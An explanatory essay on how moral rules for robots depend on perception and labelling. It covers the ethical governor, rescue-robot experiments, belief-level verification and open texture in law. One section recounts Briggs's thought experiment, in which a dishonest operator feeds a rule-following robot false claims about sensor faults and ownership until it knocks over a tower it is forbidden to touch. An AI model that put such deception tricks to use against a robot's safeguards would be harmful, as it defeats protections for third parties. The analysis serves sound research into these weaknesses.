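# Connecting moral rules to what robots perceive: harm, persons, consent and combatants

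## What must a robot perceive before it can follow a moral rule?

Machine ethics is research on how to make machines behave according to moral standards. One of its oldest ideas is to write the standards down as rules and have the machine check each action against them. The most famous rules of this kind are the Three Laws of Robotics, which the novelist Isaac Asimov wrote for his stories. The First Law begins "A robot may not injure a human being". Whichever rules are right, anyone who wants a real robot to follow them must first connect words such as "injure", "person" or "consent" to the numbers the robot gets from a camera, a microphone and a few force gauges. The rules protect people only as well as that connection works.

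In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) distinguish the ethics *of* robots, which concerns how people should build and use them, from ethics *for* robots, the rules that should govern a robot's behaviour while no human is supervising it. They think almost any healthcare robot would need the rule "do no harm", but argue that the rule only seems simple.

Greenberg (2020), in *Deciding Machines*, finds three questions in the opening of Asimov's First Law, "A robot may not injure a human being": what counts as a human, how a human can get hurt, and which things could do the hurting. To answer them, a robot has to pick out the people in a scene, know something about how bodies and minds are harmed, and judge what nearby objects could do to the people present. Greenberg objected that image-labelling software took no account of any of this. It could label a picture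 "child", "table" and "knife" without indicating that the child can suffer or that the knife can wound. Jebari and Greenberg (2026), in *Machine Understanding of Harms*, have since analysed verbs such as "crush" and "poison" to identify the objects and conditions a machine would have to track.

In the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR) blog post *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, Texas A&M rescue roboticist Robin Murphy gives an example of a builder skipping the first question. A researcher told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot actually avoided heat sources, including people. Heat was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a term in the rule. The robot presumably also avoided radiators, and it might have failed to avoid a person in a well-insulated suit.

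### From the camera to the rule

A hypothetical care robot uses an arm with a gripper to help nursing home residents out of their chairs. It works under the rule "do not take hold of a person without their consent". The robot stops in front of a resident and asks whether she would like help getting up, and she answers.

A robot's perception starts with its sensors. The camera outputs a grid of colour values many times a second, with a distance for each point. A force sensor in the wrist outputs a few numbers for push and twist, and the microphone outputs a sound wave. None of this data is labelled with the words a moral rule uses, such as "harm" or "person".

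Classifiers then assign labels to the sensor data, usually with a confidence score. One takes the image and outputs "person, 0.97" for the region where the resident sits, and the robot relies on that label to apply the word "person" in the rule. Another takes the gripper's position and the force reading and outputs "contact" or "no contact". "Take hold" depends only partly on this label, because a brush of the knuckles and the start of a grip can briefly produce the same force. For "consent", the robot needs a speech recogniser to turn the sound into text and a classifier to label that text, including any recognition errors, as agreement or refusal.

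The labels then go into the symbolic state, which is the list of statements the machine currently treats as true. It might contain "resident 4 is a person", "the gripper is empty" and "resident 4 consents to being held". A simple design drops the confidence scores at this point, so a label scored 0.97 and one scored 0.61 both become "true".

A list of present facts is still not enough, because the rule concerns something the robot has not yet done. The robot also needs a world model, an internal representation of its surroundings that predicts what an action would cause. Given the command to close the gripper, the model outputs the predicted state "the gripper holds the forearm of resident 4". The robot needs this kind of prediction to apply both "take hold" and "consent", since the resident must still consent when the gripper touches her, a second or two after she answers.

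The robot applies the rule only at this stage. A checking program compares the predicted state with the rule and outputs "permitted" or "forbidden", and the motors move or stay still. The checker itself interprets only the words "not" and "without". Earlier stages have already determined whether the rule's other words apply.

### The labelling function

In logic, a predicate is an expression, such as "is a person" or "holds", that becomes true or false once its blanks are filled in. "*x* is a person" has one blank, and "*x* holds *y*" has two. A moral predicate is a predicate in a rule, such as "harms" or "consents", whose truth in a situation determines whether the rule applies.

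Researchers who train robots by reward on tasks written in logical notation use the term "labelling function" for the step that fills in the truth values. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, write it as L : S → 2^AP, where S is the set of possible states of the world, AP is a fixed list of basic statements, and 2^AP is the set of all possible selections from that list. So L takes a state and returns the statements that are true in it. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the function as a set of event detectors, each of which triggers when its statement holds.

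For the care robot three statements will do:

- p: the thing within the gripper's reach is a person
- h: the gripper has hold of it
- c: that person consents to being held

Three statements that can each be true or false give eight combinations. In the notation of temporal logic, the rule is G ¬(p ∧ h ∧ ¬c), or "at all times, not (p and h and not c)". It excludes only the combination in which p and h are true and c is false. L determines whether this morning's events fall under that combination or under the permitted one in which c is also true, but the formula doesn't specify how to compute L. The robot could derive c from the resident's words, her posture or the temperature of the room, and the formula would be the same, as would any proof that the checker applies it correctly.

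Much of the literature assumes that the basic statements are observable in the environment, perfectly or with some noise, according to *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025). Li and colleagues add that nearly all methods in this family rely on labelling functions that people wrote by hand, using the simulator in which the robot trains. This is much easier in a simulator, where the program already stores the position and type of every object, than in a nursing home. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, object that treating the labelling function as a black box invites errors and makes the formulas harder to interpret, which undermines one of the main reasons for using logic.

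One way to avoid programming a separate detector for each predicate is to define the predicate inside the logic, as a formula that a general-purpose solver can evaluate. For example, a warehouse robot has reached a particular box if (x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r², the identifier is "H123", and the weight is below 10. This suits distances and weights, which are numbers the robot already has, but nobody has a comparable formula for consent. Even in the warehouse, the result depends on the inputs being correct. If the weight comes from an inventory database and the entry is wrong, the predicate can be true for a box that is too heavy.

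In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) call it unrealistic to assume that the mapping from observations to symbols is known, so they have the machine learn it. In one of their test worlds, a Minecraft-style grid, a typical task is to reach an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order without touching lava. The learning program receives the task as a logical formula, images of the grid, and a reward of 1 when it has fulfilled the formula, −1 when it has made fulfilment impossible, and 0 otherwise. It is not told which pixels are lava, yet it performs nearly as well as a program that has the true labels. This is an advance, but the reward is still computed from the true labels, which the game environment has. Training a nursing-home robot this way would need someone who always knew whether the resident had consented.

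Li and colleagues distinguish the true labelling function, L*, which their robot cannot observe, from L̂, the estimate it learns from a limited set of labelled examples. The robot computes its reward from L̂, but the researchers judge it by the true meaning of the task. A machine can therefore comply with a rule in two senses. It complies by belief if the rule is satisfied in its symbolic state, under L̂, and in fact if the rule is satisfied in the world, under L*. Suppose a care robot must not lift a person without consent. If it labels "no" as agreement and lifts the resident, it complies by belief but not in fact, and its log shows no violation because the robot writes the log from its symbolic state. If it labels a coat on a chair as a person and picks it up without consent, it breaks the rule by belief but not in fact.

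### The symbol grounding problem

Li and colleagues imagine your boss telling you to "get the *dax*, then throw away the *blick*". You understand the grammar and the order of the steps, but you cannot start because you don't know what a dax or a blick is. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the general problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), where he asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads to further entries, so the learner never finds out what any word means. A computer that manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in the same position. Its symbols have no meaning of their own, only a meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" for the people who read them. If the care robot's programmer had named the consent variable "q17", the robot would behave exactly as before. Researchers use the term "grounding"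 for connecting a symbol to the things in the world that it stands for.

Harnad thought that expecting a camera to solve the problem badly underestimated the work of picking out the objects and events that symbols refer to. He proposed building from the senses upward. The system first forms internal copies of its sensory input, which let it tell two inputs apart. A learned detector then reduces these copies to the features that distinguish members of a category from things easily confused with them. Names attach to the detectors, and combining names produces new terms. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who knows that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can identify a zebra at first sight. Harnad suggested neural networks for the detectors, and the care robot gets from image to label to rule in much the same way. Combining names passes on mistakes as well as meaning.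 If the horse detector responds to mules, the system will identify a mule with painted stripes as a zebra.

Fifteen years later, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, against a strict test they called the zero semantical commitment condition. Under this condition, the designer may not build meanings into the machine, and nobody may supply them from outside. The machine must develop them itself by interacting with its surroundings and with other machines. All eight proposals failed. A network that learns from labelled examples takes its meanings from whoever chose the examples. A network that finds patterns without labels still needs built-in feature detectors and a person to check whether the patterns make sense. Kismet, a robot head at MIT, learned the word "green" from a trainer who held up a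 green object, which Taddeo and Floridi judged little different from uploading a lookup table. In their own later proposal, *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, a symbol first stands for the internal state produced when the machine performs an action, such as turning left.

A moral rule needs less grounding than this strict test suggests. A robot that worked out its own private meaning for "consent" would be no use to the residents, who need its meaning to match theirs. A rule that protects people should take its meaning from them. Harnad conceded in a footnote that grounding is strictly a problem for those who model minds. He wrote that AI in general can do without it wherever ungrounded symbols work well enough, though robotics and machine vision might gain from it. Taddeo and Floridi likewise allow that the proposals they reject may work well enough in actual machines.

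*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), a later paper by Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, distinguishes grounding through bodily perception, through reliable channels of information from the world to the symbol, and through membership of a community that gives and asks for reasons. The care robot's rule needs at least the reliable channel, so that its label for consent is true when the resident consents and false when she does not. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé hold that language models lack all three and rely on the grounding in human texts, and they extend this conclusion to models that also process images and to present-day robots. However, *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports that grounding can arise inside models trained on words and images. Coelho Mollo and Millière, as summarised in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026),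 argue that language models can refer to things without having a body. Whichever side is right, a nursing home would still not know how often its robot mishears a refusal.

### Undefined, invisible or misread

Suppose the robot helps the resident up, and she later complains that it had no right to take hold of her. Three different things may have gone wrong, and people who discuss such cases often fail to distinguish them.

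A term in a moral rule may be undefined for a particular case. Suppose a woman leans on a robot's forearm and it stiffens its joints so that she won't fall. A nurse and the woman's daughter could watch the recording, agree about every movement and still disagree about whether the robot took hold of her. Better sensors would not settle their disagreement. Someone has to decide what the rule means here, and no definition written beforehand is certain to cover every such case. Philosophers call this problem open texture.

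The fact that decides whether a moral rule applies may be invisible to the robot's sensors. A resident may nod because she thinks the robot is asking about breakfast, and the camera will record the nod but not the misunderstanding. If two situations produce identical sensor readings but the resident consents in only one, any function of those readings will give both the same label and be wrong about one of them. Training cannot change that, so the robot needs another source of information, such as a second question, a note from the night nurse or a memory of what she said yesterday. The grid world of Pannacci and colleagues has a small version of this problem. A single image shows where the machine is but not what it has already visited, so the machine has to keep track of the past.

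The classifier may also be wrong even when the evidence is there. For example, a woman may say "no, don't" clearly enough to be understood on the recording, but the speech recogniser outputs "go on". More training or a better microphone might prevent the error. This is the failure that engineers routinely measure, and anyone can use their measurements to work out how often a rule will fail.

A rough two-step test can show whether a robot's failure to apply a moral rule comes from an undefined term, missing sensor information or a faulty classifier. If several sensible people who have all the facts still disagree about whether the robot took hold of a person, or whether she consented, the term is undefined for that case. If they agree, a second group sees only the robot's sensor data. If that group cannot tell what happened, the sensors probably did not capture the relevant fact. If it can,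 the classifier is at fault. This second step is imperfect because software sometimes picks up signals that people miss.

The undefined cases are also a problem for the assumption that a true labelling function, L*, exists. Li and colleagues assume it does, even though their robot cannot observe it. This is reasonable for "red" and "triangle" in a simulated grid. But where "consent" has no settled answer, there is no L* to approximate, and no fact about whether the robot complied until somebody makes a decision. A consent classifier's accuracy figure can easily make this easy to miss, because it measures agreement with the people who labelled the test recordings, and they may have been guessing on the hard ones.

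## What did the builders of rule-following robots take as given?

Researchers can avoid the labelling problem when building a rule-following robot by writing the labels by hand or measuring positions with laboratory equipment. In logical machine ethics, researchers write moral standards as formulas and have a program reason over them. Critics accuse them of avoiding the labelling problem in these ways and so treating the hard part as already solved. This is fairly easy to check, because the builders usually described where their systems got their facts.

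### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype "ethical governor" in 2009. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe bounds. The ethical governor sits between an armed robot's control software and the hardware that carries out commands. When the software outputs a command to use lethal force, the governor checks the command against a list of constraints and allows or blocks it.

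Every constraint is a record with the same fields. One gives its type, either prohibition or obligation. Others give its origin (the laws of war or the orders for a particular mission), a switch that turns it on or off, a category, and two descriptions for human readers. The field that the program evaluates against the facts is the logical form. For the ban on attacking cultural property, it is

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

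If both statements are true, the prohibition applies. The long description sets out the law in ordinary words, but the program never interprets it.

The perception system has to supply the statements. For each thing it detects, it outputs a pair (p, λ), where p is a perceptual class such as "combatant" or "noncombatant" and λ is a measure of certainty. Before the mission, people set a threshold τ for each class. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, (combatant, 0.93) would pass. If the output were (combatant, 0.88), the robot could not attack, but it could manoeuvre to get better evidence.

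The governor then runs its checks in a fixed order. It first requires that the target be discriminated, meaning identified with enough certainty. It then evaluates all the active prohibitions and blocks the attack if any of them applies. If none applies, it looks for an obligation to attack and blocks the attack if there isn't one. If the attack passes these checks, the governor compares the expected harm to bystanders and buildings with the military importance of the target. This logic is cautious, since the robot holds fire unless several separate conditions evaluate as true.

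All of this depends on λ, however. Arkin's team said a major assumption of their research was that a robot could discriminate targets accurately despite the fog of war, with a suitable measure of uncertainty. They believed this would eventually be possible and designed the governor to act on the information once it was available. They had not yet settled how the robot should revise its certainty when it received outside intelligence.

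They demonstrated the governor in a simulator. In one scenario, a drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the control software commands an attack. The governor's list of statements includes "target is discriminated" and "target in proximity of a cultural landmark", so the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack. In another, an enemy convoy has stopped near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor allows an attack that spares both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi.

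These demonstrations are evidence that the governor draws the intended conclusions from its statements, but they did not test whether a sensor could supply those statements, for example whether a drone can tell soldiers from other mourners. In the cemetery scenario, the governor blocked the attack because its builders had already classed cemeteries as cultural landmarks. The prohibition covers buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity, and historic monuments, and a cemetery is not obviously any of these.

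### The rescue robot

Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory used physical robots, so at least some of the robots' facts had to come from measurement. They started from a thought experiment in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The robot can stay safe by standing still, or it can step into the person's path and make her stop.

To find that option, the robot runs a "consequence engine", a simulator of itself and its surroundings that predicts the result of each action it could take next. It scores a safe result 0, a low-speed collision 4 and falling into the hole 10 (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015, *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*). Standing still scores 0 for the robot and 10 for the person, while moving into her path scores 4 for both. If every action leaves the person equally safe, the robot chooses whatever is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses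 the action with the lowest score for the person, which here is moving into her path.

Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield's account of the first trials, shows how much of the scene the researchers supplied. A second small robot stood in for the human and drove straight towards a "hole", which was a square of floor whose position the researchers gave to the rescuer. The rescuer headed off the other robot in every run. The researchers then added a second stand-in, which headed for the hole at about the same time as the first. In 33 runs the rescuer saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. In those 14 runs it had enough time to reach one, but it started towards one, switched to the other and arrived too late for both. Its consequence engine ran again every half second and kept no memory of its previous choice.

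A Vicon motion-capture system tracked the robots around the arena using markers on their "hats". *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) reports that the consequence engine takes its starting picture of the scene from an object tracker and models each stand-in as an object that keeps moving in a straight line. In a later variation, the rescuer respects another robot's choice to walk into danger only if it hears a set phrase. The rescuer calls out "danger!", and if the other robot answers "ok, understood", the rescuer relabels it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and leaves it alone.

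Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, repeated the experiment with two humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. Four overhead cameras located reflective beads on the robots' helmets 30 times a second. Two small tables had their own bead patterns, and the researchers designated one as dangerous. The program guessed that the "human" was walking to the table closest to the direction of its gaze.

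The program then had to work out whether the "human" would come to harm. For each possible action it predicted d, the final distance in metres between the "human" and the dangerous table, and calculated

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The value of q rises from near 0 beside the table to near 1 far from it. The program treated the "human" as safe if q was above 0.75, so "harm" in this experiment meant ending up within about 36 centimetres of a particular table. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the numbers in the formula arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results. That is reasonable for a test of the control software, but it doesn't show how a robot would recognise a dangerous place that nobody had marked. The robot also never had to recognise a person, and someone who walked into the arena without a helmet would have been missing from the tracking data.

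### Proofs about beliefs

Computer scientists at the University of Liverpool wanted more than a run of successful trials. They used model checking, a technique in which a program works through every possible execution of another program to see whether any of them breaks a stated requirement. The usual safety requirement is □¬bad, where □ means "at all future moments", like the G in the care robot's rule. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, replace it with

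□ B ¬bad

where B means that the decision-making program believes what follows. A belief here is simply an entry in the symbolic state. The new requirement is that the program always believes nothing bad is happening, and what they prove is compliance by belief.

They chose this deliberately, because proving □¬bad would require a model of the world, and any such model contains assumptions that users, and even the modellers, may not notice. The world also has endlessly many states, while the program has a limited number of choices. So they feed the program every possible combination of incoming perceptions and check what it chooses in each case. They think it is most important to establish that the program never deliberately takes an option it believes to be unsafe, which is also what one would ask of a human operator with the same information. They state that their guarantees cover the system's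 decisions and not its effects on the world.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied the method to a new version of the rescue robot. Model checking needs a finite world, so they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid containing a hole in the middle, a robot and two "humans". For each possible action, the grid program returns a list of outcomes such as ⟨human, hole⟩. The verified component adds up how serious the outcomes are for the humans, keeps the actions with the lowest total, and then does the same for the robot. It relies on the grid program to identify when a human is in danger. The grid program generates ⟨human, hole⟩ whenever a human stands on a square next to the hole.

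They could not prove that the humans never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human it needed to reach. They therefore had the grid program issue two extra perceptions, one when a human was in danger and one when the robot had a safe path to a human. With these they proved that if the robot believes human 1 is in danger and believes it has a path to human 1, it never comes to believe that human 1 has fallen into the hole. The theorem covers only the robot's beliefs, so a robot that failed to register the fall would also satisfy it.

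Selmer Bringsjord has worked since at least 2006 on a more ambitious programme based on deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, describe it in four steps. The builder chooses an ethical theory, automates proofs about what it requires, builds the automated reasoner into a robot's operating system, and installs that system in a physical robot. Bringsjord and his colleagues note that the robot's perceptions must be "transduced" into formulas before this reasoning can start.

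Their example shows what such formulas contain. A NATO squad has intelligence that terrorists are using an old hospital to prepare an attack on civilians, and it must decide whether to destroy the building. The decision depends on this formula:

∃p (Inside(p, building) ∧ PlanningAttack(p)) ∧ ∀p (Inside(p, building) → ¬Civilian(p))

In words, the claim is that somebody inside is planning an attack and nobody inside is a civilian. Three drones and a wall-penetrating radar send reports to a program that has to resolve conflicts between them. A radar might well detect that somebody is inside, but it is much harder to see how a radar or a drone would detect that this person is planning something or is a civilian. Most of the moral difficulty lies in those two predicates.

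Bringsjord and colleagues do account for wrong reports. One of their drones is faulty. Another, flying high, detects nobody and concludes that the building is empty, partly because its stored self-description lists it as state of the art at such scans. The adjudicating program treats a statement as more reasonable, other things being equal, if more of the devices believe it. This helps when one device is broken but not when they all miss the same thing, and none of them has an obvious way to sense civilian status.

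### A perfect reasoner with the wrong inputs

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012), Gordon Briggs argued that a robot could behave unethically even if somebody finished Bringsjord's programme and gave it a flawless ethical reasoner. This is because something still has to turn the robot's perceptions and background knowledge into the reasoner's inputs. Briggs wrote that machine ethics had not yet addressed this problem directly.

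To set moral reasoning aside, Briggs imagined a robot with only one rule, which makes the reasoner trivial to build. The robot must not knock down a tower of soda cans that its operator does not own. It has information about who owns each colour of tower, and the red one belongs to someone who is not in the room. The operator is dishonest and wants the red tower knocked down.

The robot refuses a direct order to knock over the red tower of cans. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, and it drives into the cans because nobody had programmed it to infer that going straight would knock them over. The programmer can add that inference, but then needs others for a tower hidden behind another tower, or for one that topples into its neighbour. Briggs connects this to the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without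 examining all of them. Adding inferences makes the robot harder to trick, but with too many it may spend its time calculating possible tricks instead of working.

In the next version, the robot can predict the crash, so the operator says that its sensor is faulty and the tower is green. The robot accepts everything its operator says, so it knocks the tower down. Briggs then enables the robot to test its sensors and trust them over the operator's word. The operator now claims that the tower's owner has given it away, and the robot knocks it down again.

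The lie about colour and the lie about ownership pose different problems for an engineer. The camera shows that the tower is red, so the robot only needs to give the camera more weight. Ownership is an institutional fact, meaning it holds because people treat something as having a certain status, and a tower looks the same before and after its owner gives it away. An honest operator might also say the same thing as a lying one. The robot therefore has to rely on somebody's word or on a record, and decide how far to trust it.

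Briggs also tries a robot that stops accepting what its operator tells it after any unethical order. This defeats the liar, but honest users complain. One had forgotten which tower was which and could not explain the mistake because the robot no longer accepted explanations. Briggs suggests that the robot could instead point out what an order would do and check whether the operator still wants it. Briggs admits that the robot would then be judging the operator's honesty from the operator's own answers.

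This is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how often such failures would happen. But it does show that a person who knows the rule can choose the one false statement that makes the forbidden action permissible, and that a correct reasoner will then reliably permit it. A list of classifier errors would not reveal this weakness.

### Wishful mnemonics

In the same year, *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) criticized the governor more sharply while arguing for a ban on autonomous lethal targeting. Sharkey called it a "back-end system" that depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody has developed yet. It has no sensors of its own and no means of telling a baby from a wounded soldier. This is a hostile but accurate description of the assumption Arkin's team had stated. Sharkey's remark that the governor has no inference engine does not fit the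 2009 prototype, which evaluated its constraints with a logic interpreter written in Lisp.

Sharkey thought the vocabulary was part of the problem and borrowed the term "wishful mnemonic" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had complained about AI researchers' habits in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). A wishful mnemonic is a name in a program that describes what the programmer hopes the program does. McDermott wrote, in a passage reproduced in *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question until proven innocent. The researcher should call it "G0034" instead and see whether anybody is still convinced. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, gives another of McDermott's examples: a program that stores "happiness is a state of mind" looks much less impressive once "state of mind" becomes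 "G1073".

Sharkey's main example is a variable that Arkin called guilt, a number that rises each time the robot registers an ethical violation, which it needs human input to do. When the number passes a set maximum, the robot stops firing. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and thinks "weapons disabler" would be a more accurate name. Briggs views the idea more favorably, as a simple substitute for a full self-diagnosis, since a robot that has made mistakes becomes more cautious without having to find their cause. The two views are compatible, because a mechanism can be useful and still have a misleading name. But a robot that relies on people to report its violations will not become more cautious after a violation that nobody noticed.

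McDermott's test gives different results for the governor and the rescue robot. If the governor's prohibition read "G0034 AND G0035", nothing in the simulation would show that G0034 had to do with identifying an enemy. The rescue robot's "human" and "danger" were grounded, but only in a helmet and a table. An observer could discover this even if the symbols were renamed G0034 and G0035, because the cameras measured the distance between the two objects.

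### The division of labour

The builders can reasonably reply that they were doing one part of a larger job. Engineers routinely divide a complicated system into modules so that different people can build and test them. One group can work on the ethical reasoner while another improves the classifiers, and a proof about the reasoner stays valid when the classifiers get better. Vanderelst and Winfield defend a separate ethical layer for similar reasons. Engineers can use the same design on different robots, inspect it independently of the rest of the software, and change its rules to suit the job. The layer can also check each action just before the robot carries it out, and keep the data behind its decisions for investigators. Dennis and colleagues add that their method is meant to make assumptions about the world explicit to the people who rely on a proof.

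The rescue trials support this reply. The robot had positions from a motion-capture system, which is about as good as perception gets, and it still lost both "humans" in 14 of 33 runs. It kept switching between them, and a better camera would not have stopped that. The grid version also made flawed decisions. Human 1 never fell into the hole but human 2 sometimes did, partly because the robot always made the same first move. By holding perception fixed, these researchers found faults in the robot's moral reasoning, so it was not an easy part that anybody could have finished later.

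A conditional guarantee also helps investigators after an accident. If a verified robot does something wrong, they know to look first at its inputs and at the hardware that carried out its commands. They would also need an independent record, such as a video, because the robot's log reflects only its beliefs.

Problems arise when people state the conclusion without its condition. Dennis and colleagues keep the condition in their formula, as the letter B. Bringsjord and colleagues say their four steps produce a machine that people can formally verify to act always in accordance with an ethical theory, but this is true only if the premises of the verification are true. Sharkey quotes Arkin as convinced that autonomous robots can perform more ethically than human soldiers. That may turn out to be right, but a simulation that begins with "target is discriminated" cannot support it. Winfield has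 been more careful. The Robohub account disclaims any suggestion that an ethicist would accept the rescue robot as ethical, and Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, writes that no ethical robots exist in the real world and none seems likely for some years.

Even with the condition stated, the division of labour works much better for some predicates than for others. If the reasoner needs the distance to the nearest obstacle, its builders can ask the perception team for a number in metres, which anyone can check with a tape measure. But when they ask for Civilian(p), they are handing over a legal and moral question specified only by a variable name. As Sharkey points out, the laws of war contain no definition of a civilian that a programmer could translate into code. The people who label the training images will therefore decide who counts, and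 no proof about the reasoner will cover their decision. Similarly, whoever chooses the governor's threshold τ, which looks like a technical setting, is deciding how much risk of killing the wrong person is acceptable, and cannot do so sensibly without knowing how often the perception system is wrong at each level of certainty.

One approach is to give the robot a narrow job and have people supply the difficult facts. Vanderelst and Winfield consider a robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine, an example from the machine ethicists Michael and Susan Anderson. If she refuses, the robot should accept her decision as long as the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it are both below a set level. A health worker could enter those values, or the robot could look them up in a database. This is probably the most realistic way to divide the work between people and robots, because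 somebody qualified makes the medical judgement in advance. The robot would still have to work out whether the patient had refused.

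## Why can moral terms not be fully defined in advance?

Philosophers and lawyers have found reasons to think that no definition of a term like "refusal" will cover every case, however many clauses it has. Suppose a robot brings a patient her medicine, and she puts the pill in her pocket and says "later". A programmer could extend the robot's definition of refusal to cover this, perhaps with a time limit. But the next patient might agree to swallow the pill only if her daughter phones first, and the definition would need another clause.

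### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described the problem in "Verifiability" (1945). He called it "die Porosität der Begriffe", the porosity of concepts, and William Kneale suggested "open texture" as the English version, according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023). Waismann imagined checking whether there is a cat next door by opening the door, seeing the cat, stroking it and making it purr. If the creature later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, it might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. Nobody has ever had to decide, so the way people use the word "cat" doesn't settle which it is.

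Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define open texture more exactly. A predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P is true of *a*. The object only has to be possible, so a word can have open texture even if everyone has always agreed about how to apply it.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague because there is no sharp point at which a man becomes tall, but people can agree on one, such as the 1.835 metres Shapiro and Roberts suggest. A more exact rule does not remove open texture, because nobody can predict what will next raise doubt about how a term applies. In Waismann's example, scientists could define gold by its spectrum and then discover a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new sort of radiation.

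People disagree about the right standard for applying some concepts, which the philosopher W. B. Gallie called "essentially contested" in 1956. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) gives justice, democracy, fairness and art as examples. One nurse may think a robot should help residents in the order they called, while another thinks it should start with the frailest. They can agree about everything the robot did and still disagree about whether it was fair. Ambiguity is a simpler problem, in which a word has two or more settled meanings. In a hospital record, "discharge" can mean that a patient went home or that a wound is leaking, and the reader only has to find out which one the writer meant.

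Writers often mix these terms up. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) note in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* that other work sometimes uses "vagueness" for what they call "ambiguity". The difference matters to a programmer because each problem needs a different remedy. A number can fix vagueness and a note about the intended meaning can fix ambiguity, but a contested concept needs someone with the authority to choose a standard.

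People must also decide cases of open texture, but they can only do so once those cases have turned up. Shapiro and Roberts quote a dictionary entry by Simon Blackburn about the word "mother". Until reproductive medicine separated the roles, the woman who produced the egg was also the woman who carried the child, so nobody had to say which role made her the mother. Shapiro and Roberts say that speakers can respond to such a change by settling the new cases one way or the other, letting the word take on several meanings, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother". A robot that meets a new kind of case cannot make that choice for everyone else who uses the word.

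One objection is that scientists can sometimes finish a definition by discovering what a thing is. They now define gold by its atomic number, and on a common view the word referred to that element even before anyone knew this. The philosopher Richard Boyd argued in 1988 that moral terms can work in a similar way. However, nobody has found a comparable property that defines consent, and what counts as consent depends partly on what people have agreed to treat as consent.

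Another criticism, made in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, is that Waismann did not satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The cat example contains both kinds of point. Stroking the animal gives you better evidence about what it is, but no amount of evidence would settle what to call a cat that had come back from the dead.

### No vehicles in the park

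Lawyers know the problem mainly through an imaginary rule against taking a vehicle into a public park, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced in 1958. Hart wrote that the rule plainly forbids a car, but asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He concluded that a general word must have "a core of settled meaning", where nobody doubts that it applies, and around it a "penumbra" of debatable cases. A judge can simply apply the rule in the core, but has to consider what the rule ought to be in the penumbra.

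If Hart was right, a robot's builders could sensibly let it handle the core cases and pass the penumbra to a human. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, argued that even the core cases are not that simple. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. It is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles in the park should keep it out. Fuller argued that ordinary cars seem easy only because everyone already has a rough idea of what the rule is for. A noisy car has to stay out whether the rule protects peace and quiet or the safety of people out for a stroll, so nobody notices that they have taken the rule's purpose into account.

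Fuller's other example is closer to a robot's situation. A law imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. An officer arrests two men there. One is a passenger who is asleep sitting upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. The other has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is not yet asleep. A robot guard with a perfect sleep detector would report the passenger and ignore the man with the blanket. If the law is meant to stop people from using the station as a bedroom, the robot would be wrong about both men, even though it correctly detected who was asleep.

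In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) defends literal meaning, replying that if words had meaning only in a particular context, people could not understand sentences they had never heard before. Even Fuller's truck example depends on literal meaning, because the truck is a problem only because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the vehicle rule. Schauer concedes that somebody might deny that a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle, so he prefers the example of the sleeping passenger, who is clearly asleep in the literal sense.

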